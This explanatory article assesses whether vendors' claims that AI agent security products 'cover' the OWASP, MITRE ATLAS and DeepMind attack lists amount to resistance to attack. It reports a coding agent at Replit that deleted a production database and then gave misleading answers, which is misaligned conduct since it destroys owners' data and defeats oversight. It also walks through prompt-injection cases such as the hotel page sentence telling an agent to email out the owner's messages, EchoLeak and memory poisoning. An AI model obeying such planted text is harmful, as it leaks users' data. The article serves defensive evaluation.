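# How to judge vendors' claims that AI agent security products cover published attack taxonomies

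## AI agents, the published lists of attacks on them, and the products sold to protect them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and acts through tools, such as email, files, a browser or a database. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent carries out the steps itself, so an attacker who can influence the model can also influence those actions. Vendors now sell security products to address this problem. Many publish tables that pair each attack in a public list with a feature of their product, and then say that the product covers the list. How much that claim is worth depends on what the lists are and what the products do.

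### How text becomes an attack

Most agents run in a loop. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes a typical example, an agent tested on copies of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn. At each step the agent receives an observation, which includes the user's task, the conversation so far and the state of the browser. It returns an action for the browser to execute, and the changed page becomes the next observation. All of this reaches the model through its context window, the material it uses to choose an action, so the window contains both the user's request and any text that strangers wrote on the page.

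An agent might be able to read web pages and use its owner's mailbox. The owner asks it to summarise a page of hotel prices, but someone has added a sentence to the page telling any agent that reads it to email the owner's recent messages to an outside address. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, the agent can carry it out with the access it already has.

This is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The hotel page is an indirect injection because the text arrives in content the agent reads while working. In a direct injection, the attacker talks to the model, as when a customer tells a shop's support agent to ignore the shop's rules. A company has much less control over who writes the pages, messages and documents its agent reads than over who can talk to the agent.

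Indirect attacks have worked on major products. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the recipient later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, the assistant collects earlier messages and attachments and sends them out, using the recipient's permissions. The recipient doesn't have to click on anything. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues) classes such thefts as "confused deputy" attacks, an old computer security term for tricking a program into misusing its legitimate authority.

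Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers largely dealt with by sending the command and the data separately. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo points out in an article by ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, that language models have no equivalent separation. Soroko therefore thinks every mitigation lowers an attack's probability of success "without reaching zero".

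### Four public lists

An attack taxonomy is a published list that sorts attacks or risks into named categories. Four matter most here, and their entries were chosen in quite different ways.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that has long published rankings of software risks. It released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says the list took more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers, and that an expert board then checked it. Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, says there was also a public consultation that included banks, regulators and national cyber agencies. The selection therefore reflects expert judgment informed by incidents. In the table below, the named cases for each entry come from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic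 Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, and the scenarios come from Sotiropoulos's slides.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's objective | Case: EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses permitted tools in a harmful way | Case: Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or passes on too much authority | Scenario: a powerful access token leaks to a lesser agent, which deletes a code repository |
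| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside component that the agent loads is poisoned or fake | Case: an exploit of a connector to the code host GitHub |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Case: Auto-GPT, an early agent, runs commands taken from a web page |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False content in memory steers later tasks | Case: an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
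| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages | Scenario: a fake peer agent intercepts instructions |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | Scenario: a false alarm leads defensive agents to shut down a network |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounded sure | Scenario: a finance clerk approves a fraudulent payment |
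| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Case: a coding agent at Replit deletes a production database |

Six entries have a named case behind them and four have only a scenario, so the evidence for those four is thinner. Not all ten are attacks in the ordinary sense. ASI08 describes how harm spreads, whatever caused it. In Sotiropoulos's account of the Replit case, the agent invented a maintenance task for itself and then gave misleading answers about the deletion. There was no attacker, so a filter for hostile text would have had nothing to catch. A single incident can also involve several entries. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives the example of a goal hijack that leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and finally to a human trusting the result too much.

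According to the vendor Fidelis Security, each entry has a description, common vulnerability patterns, documented attack examples and mitigation steps. Fidelis also notes that a longer OWASP taxonomy of 17 threats underlies the ten. That format includes no test that a product could pass or fail, although the launch post's title calls the list a "benchmark". On its page for the document, OWASP (2025) more modestly calls it a "clear starting point" for reducing risk.

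The older OWASP list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, covers software built on large language models in general. For the August 2026 revision, its editors checked practitioners' opinions against recorded incidents. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that its classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The ranking gives the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter, because the editors believe one noisy year of data should not overturn a collective judgment.

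The two sources disagree sharply about prompt injection. It ranks first, yet it would not make the top ten on raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if real attacks were rarer or went unnoticed. The ranking is best read as a list of what practitioners worry about, adjusted somewhat for recorded incidents. The other nine risks, in the order given by SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, are leaks of sensitive information, excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs), compromised outside components, poisoned data or models, runaway use of computing resources, misinformation, exposure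 of hidden material such as the system prompt, flaws in the vector indexes that models use to look things up, and careless handling of model output. The entries explain the risks and give attack scenarios and mitigations for developers and security staff. The document also maps its risks to other frameworks, including the agentic list. Its central advice is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to design the surrounding system to limit the damage.

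MITRE ATLAS, run by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is much larger and has no ranking. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics, techniques and mitigations, created because traditional security models miss some of the attack paths that AI opens. A tactic is the attacker's aim at a given stage, and a technique is a method of achieving it. One version from autumn 2025 held 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). It also added a useful feature that a flat list of ten lacks, a maturity field that records the level of evidence for each technique. "Feasible", for instance, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Entries come from MITRE's own research and from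 outside contributors. After analysing the open-source agent OpenClaw against ATLAS, MITRE (2026) invited industry researchers to help extend the matrix. Teams mainly use ATLAS for threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and by what route. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), recommends a shared vocabulary of this kind because without one teams overlook risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise".

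*AI Agent Traps*, published in 2026, is a research paper by five authors at Google DeepMind. Franklin and colleagues started from the parts of an agent and asked how hostile content could reach each of them. That gave six categories:

- content injection, aimed at what the agent perceives
- semantic manipulation, aimed at its reasoning
- cognitive state traps, aimed at memory and learning
- behavioural control, aimed at its actions
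- systemic traps, aimed at many agents at once
- human-in-the-loop traps, aimed at the person supervising

The first five divide into eighteen named mechanisms. A typical entry explains the mechanism and then reviews published experiments. The entry on content injection, for example, cites a study of 280 web pages in which instructions hidden in the page code altered the models' summaries in 15 to 29 per cent of cases.

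Franklin and colleagues warn that the categories overlap and that systemic and human-in-the-loop traps are still more theoretical than the rest. Franklin made a stronger claim in a social media post, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper is the better guide, since it describes one mechanism, a payload split into harmless-looking fragments across several sources, as "currently more hypothetical". Franklin and colleagues offer the framework as a research agenda. They write that many of the categories have no standard benchmark, and that without systematic evaluation the robustness of agents in use "remains unknown".

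No security vendor co-wrote the DeepMind paper, though Google builds agents itself. Vendors did take part in the agentic list, the LLM list and MITRE ATLAS. The agentic list's other co-lead, Keren Katz, works at the security company Tenable, and its review board included staff of Cisco, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OWASP (2026) names F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors of the wider project. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, has ties to all three. Its chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, sat on the agentic list's review board. Cyber Security News names Rock Lambros as a lead of the 2026 LLM list, and OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI* identifies him as a director at Zenity. Zenity reports that its collaboration with MITRE added 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS.

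A company that helped write a list's categories will find it fairly easy to sort its product into them, so a buyer should be less impressed by the fit. Vendors' involvement isn't evidence that anyone slanted the entries, and a list written without vendors would probably be worse because they see many attacks.

### Where the products act

A control is a product feature meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack. Vendors' names for their controls vary widely, so it is easier to sort controls by the point at which they act. The hotel page example shows the differences between them.

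A guardrail is a filter or model that inspects text going into or out of an agent and flags or blocks what looks malicious. It would check the hotel page for the planted sentence. Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* advertises a guardrail product, and the company's chief architect contributed to the OWASP list. Guardrails must recognize an attack to stop it, so they can miss a malicious sentence or block a harmless one.

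A tool call is a model's request to use one of its tools, and an action policy is a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits which tool calls an agent may make. A policy that allowed mail only to colleagues would stop the theft even if nothing had recognised the sentence as hostile. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, quoted by ReversingLabs, makes the general point that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is probabilistic. But it is hard to write rules that stop the attack and still let the agent work. Sotiropoulos describes tool misuse as harmful sequences of legitimate tools that remain "in policy".

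Identity and permission systems control the credentials that an agent holds. An agent that only summarises web pages doesn't need access to the user's mailbox, and without that access an attacker can't use it to steal email. Okta's *AI agent attack vector* recommends treating each agent as a separate identity and granting access only when needed. Such a system reduces what a fooled model can reach, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool.

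Scanners examine an agent's tools, plug-ins and settings, usually before it runs. They look for components that come from an unverified source or have changed since someone approved them, and for permissions that are too broad. A scanner might warn that this agent can read the open web and send email to any address. It would not detect the planted sentence, which the attacker can add after the scan.

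Monitoring products record what agents do and raise an alarm at unusual behaviour, such as the use of an unexpected tool or contact with a new correspondent. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize, also quoted by ReversingLabs, would put most of the effort into monitoring because, he argues, an agent's behaviour is generated afresh on each run, so nobody can approve it in advance. His argument is persuasive for faults that build up slowly. In the hotel case, the alarm may come after the messages have been sent, unless the product can also hold them back.

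Many vendors sell several of these together, so the name of a product says little about which control would act on a given attack.

### Coverage and robustness

A coverage claim is a vendor's statement that its controls address the categories of a taxonomy. For example, Palo Alto Networks, which collaborated on the OWASP list, claims "mitigation coverage across all 10 OWASP Agentic AI risks" in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*. Mapping controls to a taxonomy is not unusual in itself. OWASP's own *Resources Library* includes a crosswalk that connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls.

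Adversarial robustness is a different property. It is how well a defense holds against attackers who try to defeat it, within stated limits on their knowledge and effort. A vendor whose guardrail scans web pages can truthfully claim a control for ASI01 whether the guardrail stops one planted sentence in ten or nearly all of them. To claim robustness, the vendor would have to report the share stopped, what the attackers knew about the guardrail, and how many times they could reword the sentence.

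## What vendors' mapping documents say when read closely

Microsoft has published several conflicting assessments of its Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit is free, open-source software that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent asks to use a tool, a policy engine checks the request before anything runs, using written rules supplied by the developer who installed the toolkit. Other parts of the toolkit give agents cryptographic identities, limit their privileges and track their reliability.

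### Four assessments of one toolkit

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the launch post of 2 April 2026, describes the toolkit as the first "to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks" and pairs each risk with a feature. Microsoft's compliance page, *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, marks all ten entries with a tick and the word "Covered".

Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* makes more cautious claims. It carries a disclaimer that it is an internal self-assessment, not an outside audit, and it rates coverage as "Full" for eight risks and "Partial" for three. One of the eight rated "Full", "Agent Untraceability", is not on OWASP's list of ten risks. Without it, the score is seven full and three partial.

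The lowest score comes from Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), which covers OWASP's older list. Microsoft rated none of the risks as fully mitigated, nine as partly covered and one as a gap. The gap is theft of the model itself, which is out of scope because the toolkit doesn't host models. The method was also stricter. Two independent scans of the code looked for controls, each control needed a specific line of code as evidence, and the assessors then tried to bypass the controls.

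Ten out of ten and zero out of ten are not directly comparable because the lists differ. But Microsoft names four pairs of overlapping risks, and the ratings differ within those pairs too.

| Agentic risk (nearest LLM risk) | Compliance page | Self-assessment | LLM mapping, with bypass tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack (prompt injection) | Covered: policy engine | Full: blocked text patterns | Partial: matches known phrases only, and not switched on by default |
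| Tool misuse (insecure plugin design) | Covered: scoped permissions | Full: lists of allowed and forbidden tools | Partial: the scanner's findings don't reach the gateway that blocks calls |
| Supply chain (supply chain) | Covered: AI bill of materials | Partial: fixed list of tools, no software inventory | Partial: one guard only reports, and signing is optional |
| Rogue agents (excessive agency) | Covered: kill switch and isolation | Full: behaviour monitor and quarantine | Partial: a person must trigger the kill switch |

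Near the end of the LLM mapping, Microsoft explains the difference by saying that the agentic mapping rests on "capability presence", meaning that a relevant feature exists. Microsoft adds that bypass testing of the agentic controls "would likely surface comparable detection-without-enforcement gaps". Much of the difference between the scores therefore comes from how much Microsoft required of a control before counting it.

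### What stands behind individual entries

The compliance page gives a short program as its example for goal hijack. An agent under a read-only policy tries to delete a production database, the policy engine blocks it, and a comment in the code reads "goal hijack prevented". But the engine has only prevented a deletion. If planted text has replaced the agent's objective, the agent can still pursue the new one with whatever tools the policy allows.

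Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, or recognize when a series of permitted actions together do harm. In Microsoft's example, the rules let an agent read a database and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent could then read the customer list and post it to a public channel, and the toolkit would approve both steps.

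The Slack case also undermines the tick for tool misuse, because it fits Microsoft's definition of that risk almost exactly. On the compliance page, Microsoft describes tool misuse as the abuse of authorised tools in unintended ways, and gives data theft through read operations as an example.

The control is still worth having, because a rule that forbids deletion will stop a hijacked agent from deleting anything, however the attacker worded the planted text. "Limits the damage from a goal hijack" would be an accurate entry, as long as the damage requires a forbidden action.

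The launch post names a different control against goal hijack, a "semantic intent classifier", which would judge a request's meaning and not just its wording. In the LLM mapping of the same month, Microsoft found only a search for known phrases, with "no semantic detection". That search misses paraphrases and attacks in languages other than English. It also doesn't scan tool results, where indirect injections arrive. An optional connection to LlamaFirewall, a separate guardrail from Meta, can fill some of these gaps if the customer installs it.

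In the self-assessment, by contrast, Microsoft rates its coverage of goal hijack "Full" based on phrase matching alone. This rating is hard to defend because Microsoft describes prompt injection as one route to a goal hijack, and the wider risk can't be easier to cover than one of its parts.

Other full ratings have similar problems:

- **Identity and privilege abuse.** The self-assessment relies mainly on redacting personal data, which does little to stop an agent from using excessive authority. On the limitations page, Microsoft says the toolkit doesn't track which credentials an agent holds or revoke them between tasks. An agent that received an email token for one task keeps it during the next, where an attacker could use it.
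- **Unexpected code execution.** The evidence is a static reviewer, a program that reads developers' code before it runs and points out dangerous constructions. It can't intervene when a running agent produces something dangerous.
- **Cascading failures.** Microsoft credits a circuit breaker, which cuts off an agent after repeated failures. One of the two pieces of evidence is a rule that warns developers when their code has no circuit breaker. The other is a rate limit.

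The documents even contradict each other about which features exist. The compliance page bases its coverage of human-agent trust exploitation on approval workflows, in which a person must confirm a risky action. In the self-assessment, Microsoft says the toolkit has no such workflows built in and suggests adding them. Yet the LLM mapping cites code that holds tool calls until someone approves them.

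The documents also disagree about software inventories. A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, so a company can check whether it uses a compromised one. The compliance page counts an AI version of this inventory as the control for supply chain risk and cites a specification document as the corresponding component. The self-assessment says the toolkit generates no inventory, but Microsoft's LLM mapping cites a source file that does generate one. The documents may refer to different packages, but a buyer reading only one of them would not know that.

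### Detection without enforcement

The main finding of the LLM mapping is a pattern Microsoft calls "Detection Without Enforcement". A detector inspects something and returns a verdict. To stop an attack, other code has to request that verdict and halt the action if the verdict is bad. For six of the ten risks, Microsoft found detectors that were not connected to any such code on the path most integrations use.

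The injection detector can scan text, but nothing calls it before the agent acts. A budget tracker counts the text an agent processes and sends warnings, but never stops the agent. A scope guard returns advice on whether an agent is changing too many files, but no code checks it. After each step, another function measures how far the output has drifted from a baseline, but approves the output whatever the result. A confidence threshold is meant to hold back uncertain actions, but it depends on a figure that none of the connected frameworks provides.

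The kill switch has the same weakness. The launch post lists an "automated kill switch" against rogue agents, but in the LLM mapping, Microsoft found only one trigger for it in the code, a command that a person types. No detection system calls it. An agent can send hundreds of messages before anyone opens a terminal, so a person may well be too late.

One exception is the toolkit's integration with Microsoft's own Agent Framework, which does stop an agent when the rogue detector recommends quarantine. Microsoft says the separation is intentional because it leaves operators in charge of enforcement. That is reasonable, since a noisy detector that blocked automatically would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. But Microsoft concedes that customers shouldn't have to write the connecting code themselves. It recommends an optional automatic connection, which it expects would close gaps in five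 risks.

Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* has a related problem. Microsoft first says that the toolkit can intercept tool calls when deployed as a sidecar, a separate program that runs next to the agent. It then adds, as a current limitation, that the agent or the software coordinating it must contact the sidecar explicitly, and that automatic interception is on the roadmap. If the agent is responsible for contacting the sidecar, a hijacked agent might skip that step.

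The bypass exercise also showed that, by default, the toolkit's audit log stored the full details of every tool call, including any passwords or personal data. This is worse than a missing connection. Microsoft calls it "a data leak pathway" and prioritizes fixing it. The compliance page lists audit logs as part of the toolkit's coverage of rogue agents.

### What happens when no rules are loaded

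Microsoft says on its limitations page that the toolkit allows every action by default if a developer installs it but forgets to load any rules. The dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". On the compliance page, however, Microsoft says that its policy engine "enforces deny-by-default".

Each statement is true of some configuration. In strict mode, the engine blocks any action the rules don't expressly permit. The starter rule sets in Microsoft's *OWASP ASI Policy Mapping*, dated May 2026, also deny everything by default. If the engine hits an error while checking a rule, it blocks the action, which is the safe choice. An empty configuration is dangerous, and a broken one can be just as bad. In a separate article, Microsoft describes a developer whose typo in a policy file "silently disables all deny rules", leaving the agent unprotected until someone notices.

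Microsoft supplies commands that check which rules are active, and it plans to add a start-up warning and a dashboard that shows whether rules are being enforced. But Microsoft also writes in its launch post that "Optional security tends to go unadopted", so a buyer should treat "covered" here as a claim about a correctly configured toolkit.

### What has changed since

Some of the disagreements may come from timing, because the toolkit is in public preview and changes quickly. Microsoft's *Releases* lists approval workflows in version 3.3.0, of 27 April 2026. Version 3.5.0, in early May, added a procedure in which an agent declares its plan, obtains approval and is then checked for departures from it, which resembles one of the improvements promised on the limitations page. Version 4.0.0, on 1 June, closed ways around the authorisation checks and extended credential redaction.

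In the note for version 3.6.0, dated 12 May, Microsoft says the toolkit's privilege rings now "enforce real isolation boundaries" and were "previously stubs", or placeholders for unfinished code. The rings are tiers of permission meant to confine untrusted agents. The launch post and the compliance page had both named them as the control for unexpected code execution, and even in the bypass-tested LLM mapping, Microsoft listed them among its strongest enforcement. The note is brief and may describe only some of the ring code, but it suggests that the control Microsoft claimed for unexpected code execution was unfinished for several weeks.

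In the self-assessment, Microsoft similarly admits that two incidents resulted from verification functions that approved every request. Such a function would pass any check that tested only whether the feature was present.

The documents' dates don't show which one is right. The compliance page's footer is dated March 2026, but the page describes an encrypted messaging system that the release notes announce as new on 22 April. The self-assessment is undated. It refers to folders that Microsoft created in version 3.3.0, the same release that lists approval workflows, so someone edited it after those workflows arrived, though perhaps only to correct the folder names. The limitations page describes version 4.0 as a future release.

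The LLM mapping is dated April 2026 and lists the toolkit's version as 1.1.0, although the release notes had reached 3.2.0 by 22 April. Its header cites OWASP's 2025 list, but its main categories come from the 2023 edition. OWASP (2026) announced another edition on 2 September, so those categories are now two editions behind. The mapping's exact findings may no longer hold. The release notes up to version 4.1.0 (9 June) don't mention the automatic connection that Microsoft recommended for its detectors, but they summarise hundreds of changes and could have left it out.

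Microsoft deserves credit for publishing most of the evidence against its own headline claim. On the limitations page, it thanks the security firm Periculo for finding the empty-configuration problem and two other outside critics, Mojar AI and Moltbook, for finding further gaps. The compliance page directs readers to those limitations. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside assessment, calls this documentation "unusually candid". A vendor that published only a launch post would look more consistent but tell its customers much less. The documentation site's menu, shown on Microsoft's *Changelog* page, now lists the cautious self-assessment and omits the older ten-out-of-ten page, but that page is still online.

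### Three other vendors

Lakera makes a guardrail that Agent Security Index, a directory of security tools, now lists as Check Point AI Guardrails. Lakera's *Security Framework Coverage* maps its products to both OWASP lists. The table has one column for what the guardrail does while an agent runs and another for what discovery and risk assessment can find in the agent's set-up. The last column, "Your architecture", sets out what the customer must do.

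That column has an entry for all twenty risks. For unexpected code execution, Lakera offers to detect dangerous behaviour and control tools, but the customer must run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm. For cascading failures, the customer must provide isolation and circuit breakers. Lakera also says it addresses insecure communication between agents only indirectly, by inspecting the content agents exchange when the customer routes it through the guardrail. Lakera labels two features "on the roadmap".

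Lakera's table is a good model for a mapping. It shows a buyer what is left to build, though not how well anything works.

Palo Alto Networks makes a broader claim with much less detail to support it. The company says in its post that it provides mitigation coverage for all ten agentic risks, but the table that follows gives only four "representative examples". The text below the table adds a control for goal hijack. The post gives no specific control for the other five risks: unexpected code execution, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation and rogue agents. The product may well have features for them, but readers can't check that from the post.

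The four examples also vary in strength. For memory poisoning, the company says it can block malicious instructions in the material an agent retrieves. For identity and privilege abuse, the "Mitigation Capabilities" column lists identifying excessive permissions, recommending narrower ones and tracing what the agent did. These three capabilities are useful, but none would stop an agent from misusing a permission it already has.

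Enkrypt AI, another security vendor, uses "covered" in yet another way. Its *Agent Risk Taxonomy* advertises "10/10 covered" for the OWASP agentic list, meaning that each OWASP entry has at least one counterpart in the company's own list of 18 risk categories. The mapping table has no column for product controls, although the page's promise of "hands-on security controls" could easily lead a reader to assume that the table includes them.

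Some of the matches in Enkrypt AI's table are loose. It lists "Bias & Toxicity" under human-agent trust exploitation, which concerns people who approve harmful actions because they trust the agent. It pairs "Policy Drift", a gradual change in an agent's behaviour, with a MITRE ATLAS technique for compromising the supply chain. That technique appears in the table under two different identifiers, so at least one is wrong. These errors show that a complete table can still contain careless matches, though they don't show that the company's products are poor.

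None of these mappings includes DeepMind's *AI Agent Traps*, which would be harder to claim coverage of. Several of its categories concern what an agent perceives and how it reasons, which Microsoft says its toolkit doesn't govern. An action policy would help most directly against traps that target the agent's actions, and even then only if the attack requires an action the policy forbids. Approval workflows would be a doubtful defense against traps that target the human supervisor, because the attacker is trying to fool the person who gives approval.

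### What "covered" can mean

Across the four vendors, the same claim stands for at least eight different things.

| Meaning | What the vendor has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matching category | A heading in its own list of risks | Enkrypt AI's entry for bias and toxicity |
| Related feature | Something on the same subject | Microsoft's redaction of personal data, set against privilege abuse |
| Partial mitigation | A control that stops some forms of the attack | Lakera's inspection of messages between agents, without proof of who sent them |
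| Detection | An alert or record that stops nothing by itself | Palo Alto Networks' identification of excessive permissions |
| Prevention | A block before the action happens | Microsoft's refusal of any tool missing from the list of allowed ones |
| Optional setting | A control that works once someone turns it on | Microsoft's signing of software components |
| Customer's duty | A recommendation that the buyer must carry out | Lakera's advice to run code in a sandbox |
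| Planned feature | An intention | Microsoft's automatic interception of tool calls by the sidecar |

Most buyers probably take "covered" to mean prevention, which is the most demanding of these. But even prevention can be narrow. For example, a list of allowed tools reliably blocks all other tools but doesn't protect against misuse of the tools it allows.

A single word in a mapping entry often hides several meanings. Microsoft's entry for goal hijack could instead read: "The toolkit prevents forbidden tool calls once you have loaded rules. It can search incoming messages for known English attack phrases if you connect the detector. It does not detect instructions hidden in tool results, which require a separate content filter." This is longer than a tick, but a customer could act on it. It also uses only information Microsoft has already published, including its advice to combine the toolkit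 with a filter such as Azure AI Content Safety.

Buyers can ask vendors to rewrite their mappings this way before testing anything. For each entry, the vendor should be able to name the control and the product version, and say whether the control is on by default and whether it blocks an action or only reports it. If a vendor can't answer, it probably based the mapping on its marketing categories rather than its software.

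### What a mapping is good for

A mapping is a good way to find gaps. When Microsoft checked its code against the LLM list, it found the leaking audit log, the unused detectors and the lack of coverage for languages other than English, then wrote recommendations for each risk. A team that only listed its product's features would have had less reason to notice what was missing. A table with ten ticks doesn't show engineers anything to fix, so the benefit depends on the team being willing to write "partial" or "gap".

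A mapping can also assign duties. Lakera's last column lists circuit breakers as a job for the customer's engineers. Without that column, each side might assume the other had handled them. A mapping can also divide duties among the parts of a single product. In its May policy mapping, Microsoft links individual rules to OWASP entries so that an auditor can trace them. The tables assign four risks (supply chain, communication between agents, human trust and rogue agents) mainly to the toolkit's other layers. Twelve rules in the starter sets carry the numbers of those four risks, but Microsoft doesn't count them as direct mitigation, which is more careful than marking every risk that has a rule named after it as covered.

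Finally, a mapping provides a shared vocabulary. A buyer who asks three vendors about ASI06 can expect all three to talk about poisoned memory, whatever each calls its product. This works only if everyone keeps to the published list. When a list of ten gains an eleventh risk, or an ATLAS technique appears under two identifiers, vendors' tables are harder to compare and a score such as 8 out of 11 is hard to interpret.

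## Why a control for every category does not establish resistance to attack

A vendor that fills in every row of a mapping asserts that, for each category, some control addresses some attack in it. Robustness requires every attack within a stated threat model to fail, or at least to succeed only rarely. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, controls and can spend. If T is the set of attacks that the threat model allows, the two claims look like this:

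- **Coverage:** for every category C, there is a control d and an attack a in C such that d addresses a.
- **Robustness:** for every attack a in T, the product stops a.

A vendor can use ten well-chosen examples to show that its product covers ten categories, but no number of examples can show that the product resists every attack, and a single successful attack disproves that claim.

A control for every category would establish resistance to the attacks in T if two further conditions were met. First, every attack in T must belong to some category on the list. Second, each category's control must stop every attack in the category that T allows, not just the vendor's example. A mapping contains no evidence that either condition is met, and it is hard to meet both at once. A list with the single category "anything an attacker might do" would leave nothing out, but proving that one control stops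 everything in it would be as hard as proving robustness directly. Narrower categories are easier to defend completely, but more attacks fall outside all of them.

A product that stops every attack in T must have something that addresses each category those attacks come from. If a category's row is empty, the product will fail against the attacks in T from that category unless the model or the customer's own systems deal with them. A full row removes that reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the product stops the attacks.

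### One category, unlimited attacks

If the attacker who planted the sentence on the hotel page has three choices for each of ten words, the sentence has 3^10, or 59,049, possible versions before any translation or reordering. In a demonstration, the vendor shows that the guardrail catches one of them.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can list every possible prompt injection attack. Natural language, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates commands from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A guardrail therefore has to generalise from the attacks its makers have seen.

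An action policy doesn't depend on an attack's wording, so a rule against emailing strangers would stop the theft in all 59,049 versions, provided every email is checked against it. But theft by email to a stranger is a far smaller category than goal hijack. Vendors can sometimes make a claim about every attack in a category if they define the category by a specific outcome and limit the claim to that outcome.

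### Attacks that combine categories

An attack can combine several categories. Ten categories form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a vendor's mapping usually has no row for any of these combinations. Franklin, who worked on the DeepMind paper, writes in a post quoted by The Decoder that traps can be "chained, layered, or distributed across multi-agent systems".

Suppose a web page leads an agent to store a false email address for the company's travel desk in its memory. A week later, the owner asks the agent to send passport details to the travel desk. The memory filter allowed the address because it checks only for instructions, and the action policy allows the email because the owner requested it. The attacker receives the passport details even though both controls worked as designed. Microsoft's toolkit has the same weakness when it approves reading a customer list and then approves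 posting it.

An attack's reliance on several steps can also help the defender, because blocking any necessary step stops the attack. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on this in its auto mode feature, where one layer inspects incoming text and another blocks dangerous tool calls. How much the second layer adds depends on whether the two miss the same attacks. If each misses 10 per cent of attacks, 1 per cent get past both when the misses are unrelated, but 10 per cent do when the misses are identical.

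Controls can undermine each other. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5.1 as a possible cyberattack, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a test of prompt injection in coding tasks in which every successful attack came through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the classifier may have sent the most dangerous attacks to the older model. Still, a safeguard against cyber misuse was passing requests to a model that attackers could hijack. A mapping could list safeguards against both cyber misuse and prompt injection without showing this problem.

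### What ten out of ten leaves out

A count of covered categories gives each category equal weight, however common or severe its attacks are. For example, a hypothetical company faces 1,000 attempted attacks a year and compares two products.

| | Attempts | Loss per success | Stopped by product A | Stopped by product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | 700 | $1,000 | 140 (20%) | 630 (90%) |
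| Unexpected code execution | 10 | $200,000 | 5 (50%) | 9 (90%) |
| The other eight categories | 290 | $1,000 | 261 (90%) | 0 |
| **All attacks** | 1,000 | | 406 (41%) | 639 (64%) |
| **Total loss** | | | $1,589,000 | $560,000 |
| **Coverage score** | | | 10 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |

Product A has a control for every category but stops only a fifth of the most common attacks. Product B covers two categories and leaves the company with about a third of the losses. A's average success rate across the ten categories is 79 per cent, which is high enough to hide the problem. Code execution makes up 1 per cent of the attempts but causes 63 per cent of A's losses.

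Product B's advantage might not last. The table's figures hold only if attackers keep doing what they did before, but they could switch to the eight categories that B doesn't cover. A buyer therefore needs to know how a product performs in its weakest category as well as its overall rate.

Nobody has reliable real-world weights to put in such a table. The OWASP editors' two sources, the practitioners' vote and the incident records, differed on prompt injection. The best a vendor can do is publish a rate for each category and let buyers apply weights that suit their business.

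### Lists record what their authors knew

New attacks keep appearing after a list is published. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents, and builds benchmarks from the results. Between July and September 2026, the set of indirect injections that Anthropic reports from these competitions grew from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. The share of cases in which an attacker beat Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent. The test set-up also changed, so the new attacks may explain only part of the rise.

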